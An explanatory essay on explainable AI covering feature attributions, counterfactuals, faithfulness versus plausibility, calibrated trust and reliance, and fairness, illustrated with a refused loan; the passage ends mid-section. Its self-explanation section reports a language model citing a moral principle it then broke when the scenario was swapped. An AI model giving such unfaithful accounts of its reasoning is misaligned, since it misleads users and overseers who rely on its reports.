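# What makes an AI explanation good enough for trust and fairness

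## What an AI explanation is and how it can be wrong

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because in machine learning, a computer derives its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Those rules may consist of millions of numbers, and neither users nor engineers can find the reason for an output just by reading them.

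A bank that uses AI to decide on loans trains a model on its records of past borrowers. A computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit who repaid and who did not. The trained model is a function, f. Its input, x, is a new applicant's details, such as an income of £30,000 and three credit cards. Its output, f(x), is the applicant's estimated risk of default. Here the estimate is 30%, which is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The explanation is what the applicant should get when they ask why. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of how a model reasons, functions or behaves that a person can understand. This includes lists of weighted factors, diagrams and sentences.

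### One output or the whole model

The applicant wants to know about a single refusal, which calls for a *local* explanation. A regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination needs a *global* explanation, which covers the whole model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which also uses the example of a rejected loan application, suggests that local explanations suit people who need a justification for a specific decision, while global ones suit a search for bias or for scientific understanding. One kind can't replace the other, because a feature can matter across the whole model but not near a particular input, or the reverse (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). For example, the number of credit cards may hardly affect the decision for most applicants but still be the reason this one was refused.

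Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. A model that is readable by design needs no such method, because a person can follow its calculation. Credit scoring began with readable models. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that lenders long relied on decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and that analysts now commonly use the post-hoc methods SHAP and LIME to interpret black-box credit models. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) lists several modern readable models, including rule lists and scorecards with whole-number points.

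Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences call for readable models, and that these are often no less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is about as accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a reason to doubt post-hoc methods in general. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so the finished model may not contain parts that people can understand and that its output also depends on. Claims that a model is readable also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recall that researchers treated attention weights,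 the numbers a language model uses to weigh the words of its input, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

### Kinds of explanation

A **feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its part in the output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, finds these numbers by experiment. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, each with some of the details switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the results, choosing the g that minimises

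L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how far g differs from the model f, πₓ makes copies closer to the real applicant count more, and Ω penalises complexity, such as the number of features with nonzero weights. The weights in g are the explanation.

SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, averages instead. Suppose that the bank's model gives an average risk of 10% over all applicants and 30% for this one. Taking the applicant's income into account first raises the estimate from 10% to 18%, and adding the credit cards raises it to 30%. In the opposite order, the cards raise it to 14% and income does the rest. Income therefore contributes 8 points in one order and 16 in the other, and SHAP gives it the average, 12. The cards get 8. With M features the general rule is

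φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where φᵢ is the number for feature i, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The numbers always add up to the gap between the average and the actual output, here 20 points. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other attribution of this additive form meets that condition together with two others they consider desirable. The proof concerns the exact values, though, which are expensive to compute. A common shortcut treats the features as independent of one another, and the calculation may then combine a £30,000 income with a mortgage that nobody on that income has.

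A **saliency map** is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), the brightness of each pixel is the size of a derivative, which measures how strongly the model's score for a label such as "dog" would respond to a slight change in that pixel. The map shows which parts of the image the model is sensitive to, but not how the model uses them. In an example from Rudin, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially alike on the same photograph.

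A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the output if all other details stayed the same. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. Many counterfactuals may be true of the same refusal, and some are of no use to the applicant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) contrasts a counterfactual about age, which nobody can act on, with one about credit cards, which the applicant can cancel. A counterfactual also describes only the model, which may be mistaken about the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the person's belief even if the belief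 is foolish.

A **surrogate** is a simpler model that imitates another model. LIME's weighted sum imitates a model near one input, while a decision tree trained on a black box's outputs can imitate the whole model. Rudin raises two objections. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which. Worse, the two models may use different features even when their predictions agree closely. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses. A surrogate could match their predictions well with a rule about race, and a defendant who read that rule would be misinformed about how the original model made its prediction.

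A **self-explanation** is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such accounts are introspection, since the model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no separate record of what produced those answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that self-explanations generally help an observer predict a model's other answers, but with some striking failures. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men and broke the principle it had cited.

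### Three questions

Three questions about the refused loan are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model is right, which depends on whether this applicant, or applicants like this one, would have defaulted. The second is whether the explanation is true of the model. An explanation that names income, for example, is true of the model only if income drove the output. Researchers call this property faithfulness, fidelity or correctness. The third is whether the explanation looks reasonable to the person reading it, which researchers call plausibility.

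Whether a model predicts accurately, whether an explanation describes the model faithfully, and whether the explanation shows how the world works are separate questions. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish the first two. Checking a model means comparing its predictions with what happened, while checking an explanation means comparing it with the model, so passing one check does not guarantee passing the other. Passing both still does not show how the world works. Oh and Jin discuss scientific models, but the point also applies to lending. A faithful report that an accurate model relies on income does not establish that low income causes default, which would take evidence from outside the model.

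Plausibility and faithfulness are the two properties people most often confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates an explanation for it. These explanations will resemble human reasons because of that training, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the decision was made. Faithfulness is also much harder to establish than plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models.

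### Four cases that a reader cannot tell apart

An explanation can look reasonable even when both it and the model are flawed. Suppose a loan officer is told that an application was refused mainly because of low income. The model may be sound and the explanation true of it. But the officer could receive the same explanation if the model relied on something improper, such as the applicant's postcode, and the explanation method missed this. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where it has legal consequences, as when a judge mistakes the explanation of a re-offending score for the model's real reasoning. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a black box when it came with a misleading explanation,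 even though it made the same wrong decisions without one. The experiment had only 41 participants, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact ratio.

Now suppose that the explanation names the application number. That looks absurd, but again there are two possibilities. One is that the model is flawed and the explanation is true. For example, the bank may have numbered its past applications branch by branch, one branch may have made many bad loans, and the model may have learned the pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on texts kept back for testing. LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The training data support their reading independently of the explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of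 those belonged to the atheism class. The other possibility is that the model is sound and the explanation method has failed, in which case the officer loses confidence in the model without good reason.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same four combinations and marks only one in which a person who judges by appearances reaches the right conclusion. Real cases are more complicated. For example, a method may attribute the effect of an applicant's payment history to their income, and this false explanation of a sound model would look normal.

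Looking more carefully does not solve this, because the officer would have to compare the explanation with the model's calculation, and anyone who could follow that calculation would not need the explanation. Expert annotation does not help either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an expert can mark the part of an image that shows the bird, but the true explanation depends on the part that the model used.

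Experiments confirm the difficulty. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps from sound and defective models. They rejected a model that had learned from wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. The maps could hardly have helped them, because for the same training image, a model that had learned the right label and one that had learned the wrong label produced maps with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. The maps were more useful for a model that had learned to rely on the background of the picture. Most participants noticed that the highlights were in an unexpected place, though some still recommended the model for sale. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*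 (2020), people who made estimates with a model's help rated its good explanations 5.37 out of 7 on average, and random ones 4.71.

### Three levels of evaluation

Inspection is not enough, so explanations need tests, which most researchers classify using a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim. *Application-grounded* evaluation has experts do the real task. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher would count the errors they catch. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation). *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation or the change in the output when supposedly important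 features are removed. This costs less than a study with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after such studies have confirmed that the type of explanation works.

Many researchers have skipped all three. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered no evidence for the method except examples that looked convincing, and only one in five included a study with users.

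But user studies do not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would never show how the model reached its answer.

High scores for faithfulness do not guarantee that people understand more. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 people, who had to predict a simulated AI's decisions about time series (curves of values over time). Each group saw curves with highlights that overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determined the decision. Predictions were less accurate at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only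 some participants predicted well above chance. Some accurate predictors described the wrong pattern when asked afterwards what the AI had based its decisions on.

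## What explanations should do for trust, and what they do

More trust in an AI system is an improvement only if the system deserves it, though companies and researchers often defend explanations by saying that people will trust a system more if it gives reasons. A loan officer who starts to believe a bad model because of its explanations will make worse decisions than one who ignores the model.

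### Trust that depends on the system

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a person's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. It defines both in relation to a *contract*, which is something people expect the system to do, such as predict loan defaults correctly or treat applicants of all races equally. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract has to be explicit, because the same credit model may be trustworthy for predicting defaults but not for treating races equally.

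People may trust a system more or less than it deserves. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a product's large budget pays for both a good model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the product because of its interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also makes the point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

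The definition suggests a test in which a researcher measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The change in trust shows how much of it was warranted. If a damaged model's explanations reassure people as much as a good model's, the trust they produce is unwarranted.

Explanations should sometimes lower trust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets the goal of avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. Jacovi and colleagues add that an explanation can make a system more trustworthy. Suppose a credit model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation shows that it is right more often for some groups of applicants. The model is no more accurate than before, but the loan officer now knows when to use it.

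Warranted trust can come from a system's record, such as its results on test cases, or from its reasoning. Explanations are supposed to provide the second kind, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. For this, the person must understand how the model really reaches its outputs, and that process must match what they already consider good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation can't give the person that understanding, and even a faithful one may not be enough for a lay person, who can follow every branch of a small medical decision tree without knowing whether the branches make medical sense.

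### The patient and the blood value

In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) describe a patient whom an AI system rates as being at high risk of a disease. The explanation mentions a high value in the patient's blood test, but that value played no part in the prediction. The patient trusts the system and changes their lifestyle to lower the value.

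The patient may find out, for instance because the value falls and the predicted risk does not. They then lose trust in the system, even if the diagnosis was right. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the system had two contracts, to predict well and to explain truthfully. It broke only the second, but the patient now has little reason to trust the first.

If the patient never finds out, they keep their trust and remain deceived. Albini and colleagues consider this unfair to the patient as well as bad for trust. They use the example to argue for descriptive accuracy, the requirement that an explanation's content correspond to how the system works internally.

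Lowering the blood value may still be medically useful, since the value may contribute to the disease even though the model ignores it. But the patient doesn't know which changes would alter the prediction. A misleading explanation is harder to correct when the patient doesn't discover it, and most probably go undiscovered, since few patients can rerun a model with one value changed. A hospital that surveyed its patients about trust would count the deceived patient as a success.

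### Counting appropriate reliance

Because a person's trust may be unwarranted, many researchers measure *reliance*, the behaviour of following the system's advice. Trust and reliance don't always go together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

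Suppose that a loan officer judges 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The officer decides each one alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. These invented counts show the result:

| Officer's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
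| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Researchers calculate over- and under-reliance either from all cases or only from those in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. Schemmer and colleagues use only the disagreements. Their *relative AI reliance* is how often the officer switched to the AI's answer when the officer was wrong at first and the AI was right. Their *relative self-reliance* is how often the officer kept a right decision when the AI's advice was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing.

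| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, all cases | (3 + 8) / 20 | 55% |
| Over-reliance, disagreements only | 3 / 12 | 25% |
| Under-reliance, all cases | 12 / 80 | 15% |
| Under-reliance, disagreements only | 12 / 30 | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| Agreement with the AI | (50 + 18 + 3 + 8) / 100 | 79% |
| Switching to the AI's answer | (18 + 3) / 42 | 50% |

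The same officer's over-reliance is 55% by one count and 25% by the other. The difference comes from the eight cases in which the officer and the AI made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the AI or on their own judgement. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads a person into an error and one that confirms an error they had already made. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten took the broader approach, ten took Schemmer's, and two used a third scheme. Percentages from different experiments may therefore not be comparable.

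Higher accuracy does not prove that people have become better at recognising wrong advice. The officer was right in 62 cases alone and in 77 with advice, while the AI alone was right in 80. The officer could reach 80 by following the AI every time, but over-reliance would then rise to 100%. Schemmer and colleagues apply the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which the officer and the AI did not.

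### What people report and what they do

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes an early experiment that varied both the quality of the model and the truth of its explanations. Participants were asked to act as moderators of a company's social media page. The 286 who remained after exclusions each marked 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then marked the same tweets again with a classifier's labels shown.

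Participants saw one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The labels came either with no explanation, with highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, or with highlights on four random words. To check the highlights, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifiers again. The genuine highlights were enough to reproduce at least 97% of the original labels, against 72% to 77% for random ones. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

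| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Genuine highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, the classifier's accuracy affected trust most, and explanations never raised it. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the medium-accuracy classifier, which fits the prediction that a patient who sees through an explanation will lose trust. But a false explanation that names a believable blood value doesn't look odd the way random highlights do. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, in which misleading explanations led people to trust a bad model, suggests that they would.

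Behaviour followed a different pattern. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, people did this in 36% of possible cases when shown faithful highlights, 17% when shown random highlights and 6% when shown none. The people who reported the most trust were misled least often. However, the best classifier made so few mistakes that each participant had only about one chance to be misled, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous.

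More recent research usually finds that explanations raise reported trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported more trust in a system that searches for good settings when it gave explanations, whether as rules, pictures or sentences. The 2019 result therefore does not hold in general, and it may reflect how little readers learn from a few highlighted words.

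People can report more trust in a system just because they feel they understand it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote for visualisations of another model's decisions. The explanations raised the average trust rating by 0.255 points. A statistical analysis linked 0.239 of those points to participants' ratings of how well they understood, and the remaining 0.016 was indistinguishable from zero. Those ratings don't measure whether people understood the model correctly. Baer and colleagues found that even fully correct highlights leave many people unable to predict what a system will do.

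Reported trust is also a weak predictor of behaviour. In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on the system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

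### Whether decisions improve

Schemmer and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of the 199 people in the analysis also saw LIME highlights on the words that influenced the AI. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them.

The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could be due to chance. Reported trust hardly changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues infer that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. This inference is shaky because the rise in AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold for significance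 (p = 0.05), and an experiment of this size could miss a small fall in self-reliance.

Other explanations have done harm as well as good. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples led people to accept correct advice more often than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw these examples were worse at sticking with their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

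A larger and more recent experiment shows the same problem with written explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. They got advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for exactly 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw written explanations. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

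Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. This too led people to follow more of the correct advice, but they rejected only 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% without the verdicts. The effect appeared for cars on which the two verdicts agreed. People took agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had made the advice correct equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted.

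The group with neither explanations nor separate verdicts followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. The group with both followed 77.4% and 64.6% respectively, a gap of 12.8 points, so it followed the AI more often but was hardly more selective. It still made more correct decisions, 66.9% compared with 61.8%, because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right on only 40% of the cars, the same behaviour would have made the group with both slightly less accurate than the group with neither, at 52.2% compared with 53.4%. Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that are correct, so by their definition it went up.

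*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows how to separate the two effects, by measuring both how much people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely and how much they lose by failing to tell when to follow it. The people judging cars could have reached 75% by always following the AI, even if they couldn't spot any of its errors. The explanations mainly reduced the loss from following it too rarely.

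Two meta-analyses suggest that these experiments are typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but the advice alone may account for most of that. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, people given explanations with the advice did only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

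*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) sets a higher standard by comparing the human-AI team with whichever of the two did better alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the teams did significantly worse on average. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, and explanations did not change this. This is compatible with Haag's small gain. In the car experiment, the best-informed group did better than the others but still fell well short of the AI's 75%.

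Most of this evidence comes from lay people. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Loan officers and doctors know more about their cases and might use explanations better. But Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists, who have expertise in AI, developed unwarranted trust in models.

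### When people check an explanation

The argument that better explanations lead to better-calibrated trust depends on people reading an explanation, judging whether its reasons are good, and rejecting the advice if the reasons are bad. It also depends on bad advice coming with visibly bad reasons. If people don't judge the reasons, a better explanation only makes the system more persuasive.

People often accept explanations without evaluating their content. Papenmeier and colleagues recount a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), quoted in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), similarly write that people read AI explanations as "a general signal of competence" and do not evaluate the content of each one. *Adjust for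 Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations if they sound plausible, without examining their accuracy or logic.

In Langer's experiment the empty reason lost its power when complying would cost people more, and a real reason then worked better. Raees and Papangelis describe the same weighing of effort against benefit in decisions with AI. People over-rely less when a mistake would matter, as with an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are rating the mood of a tweet. A simple inequality expresses the trade-off. Checking is worthwhile if

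p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and a bad loan costs £4,000, then checking is worth up to £400 per application.

The stakes in experiments are much lower. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct decision. Half of the advice participants received was wrong, so checking it would have earned them an average of 6 extra cents per review, even if they caught every error. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50 regardless of accuracy. Accepting advice uncritically may be sensible on such terms, and people with more to lose might check more. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment does not measure trust at all if participants have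 nothing at risk.

Higher stakes do not help if d is close to zero. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people decide well only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer, and finds that lists of important features rarely improve reliance. In the refused loan example, an officer who reads that income contributed 12 points and credit cards 8 learns something about the model, but cannot tell from those numbers whether this applicant would default. If a note instead points to three missed payments on a bank statement, the officer can check the statement.

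An explanation of this kind can be useful without being faithful. The missed payments are a reason to refuse the loan whether or not the model used them, so the officer can decide well without knowing how the model reached its answer. That is enough for a person who only wants the right decision, but not for the patient, who wants to know what would change the system's prediction, or for an applicant who suspects that the model used their postcode.

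*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best kind of support depended on the task. Written explanations from a language model worked best for logical reasoning in words, probably because a reader can check each step of such an argument. Checking the underlying evidence may also protect people from the persuasive effect of explanations. In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence reported relying less on the system, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, however, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

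Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to engage with an explanation before they decide. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites Buçinca and colleagues' finding that it reduces over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with second opinions, among the measures that improved reliance, while explanations based on features or examples had no effect. However, people dislike the extra work. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca's participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would have rejected the ones that protected people best.

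Feedback that tells people the right answer after each decision may be the most promising aid. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected, comparing each human–AI team with the better of the two partners working alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner, while teams given both performed 0.30 better, although the range of uncertainty for the second figure, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference where there were no explanations. This fits the idea that explanations help once people can learn which kinds of reasons go with right answers.

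However, the evidence is thin. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not, so the studies with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback is also hard to provide where explanations matter most. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could train its loan officers on past loans with known outcomes, but those records cover only the people it accepted.

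## What explanations should do for fairness, and what they do

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) identifies seven typical claims about how explanations benefit fairness, drawn from 175 articles, and raises caveats about these claims.

Three claims about explanations and fairness need separate evidence. The first is that a misleading explanation is unfair in itself, even if it misleads everyone equally. The second is that explanations help people notice and correct a model's bias. The third is that explanations should be equally good for all groups, so that a bank's explanations to women, for example, are as faithful as those to men. Explanations could meet the third standard and still fail to help a loan officer notice discrimination.

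### Misleading everyone equally

In AI research, fairness usually means that a system does not treat some groups worse than others. Albini and colleagues call such unequal treatment *selective unfairness*. They contrast it with *uniform unfairness*, in which badly founded explanations mislead all users alike. The patient who tries to lower a blood value that the system ignored suffers uniform unfairness, because the system would mislead any other patient in the same way.

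Albini and colleagues take both ideas from a 2019 report by the European Commission's expert group on AI. The report's principle of fairness calls for a just distribution of benefits and costs, without discrimination, and requires that AI never deceive people or unjustifiably restrict their freedom of choice. Albini and colleagues consider uniform unfairness no less important than bias, but note that researchers have paid it less attention.

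If everyone receives an equally false explanation, nobody is worse off than anybody else, so "unfairness" may be the wrong word. The obvious complaint is that the system misled them. "Deception" usually implies intent, so it fits an organisation that knows its explanations are false and sends them out anyway. "Misleading" is more accurate when an explanation method produces false reasons without the bank or the developer knowing.

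There is still a good argument that such explanations are unfair, because fairness also concerns how decisions are made. If a bank gives an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal, the applicant cannot correct an error in its records that caused the refusal, or object that the real reason was improper. Similarly, a trial is unfair if the defendant never learns the real charge, even if the court treats every defendant this way.

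A test that only compares groups cannot detect explanations that are equally inaccurate for each group. If an explanation method is right half the time for both men and women, the difference between them is zero. An assessor therefore also needs a minimum standard that explanations must meet for everyone. Equally false explanations may also harm some people more than others, since an applicant with a financial adviser is more likely to discover the error.

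### Noticing that a model is biased

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help people see that a model is unfair. They trained a simple model to predict re-offending from a defendant's race, age, charge and criminal record, using the Florida data behind the COMPAS controversy. One version learned from the raw data and gave race a weight of 0.177. Another learned from data the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias, and gave race a weight close to zero (−0.036). Even in the raw version, race seldom decided the outcome. Changing a defendant's race reversed the prediction in only 23 of the test cases, all borderline.

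The 160 participants each judged six defendants. They first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the model's way of reaching it was. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

| Style | What it tells the reader | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature counts for or against re-offending | Whole model |
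| Demographic | How many past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | Which change to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction | One prediction |
| Case-based | How many past defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome | One prediction |

Participants rated the raw version as less fair than the processed one. They also rated predictions that depended on the defendant's race as less fair, and the two local explanation styles made this difference larger. A sensitivity explanation shows directly when race changed the prediction, for example that the model would have predicted no re-offending if the defendant had been Caucasian. An influence explanation shows the same weight for race in every case, so readers have to work out whether race changed a particular prediction.

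The effect depended on participants' prior views about the use of race. About a third considered it fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the raw version as less fair. Sensitivity explanations lowered fairness ratings only among people who objected to the use of race. The sensitivity result is tentative because it became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' prior views to the analysis (p = 0.66 before, 0.03 after).

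Participants also tended to rate case-based explanations as less fair than the global styles, and people who already trusted machine learning became more confident in the model's fairness when they saw a global explanation. A company could therefore improve its fairness ratings by changing the style of its explanations, without changing the model.

### Bias through a proxy

The participants in this experiment could read the word "race" in the explanation. Many models don't have race as a feature but discriminate through a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic, as a postcode can with race. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations also expose this indirect bias.

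The researchers took real applications from the lending website Prosper and added an invented gender or university to each. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which served as a proxy for gender. They then trained models to be biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

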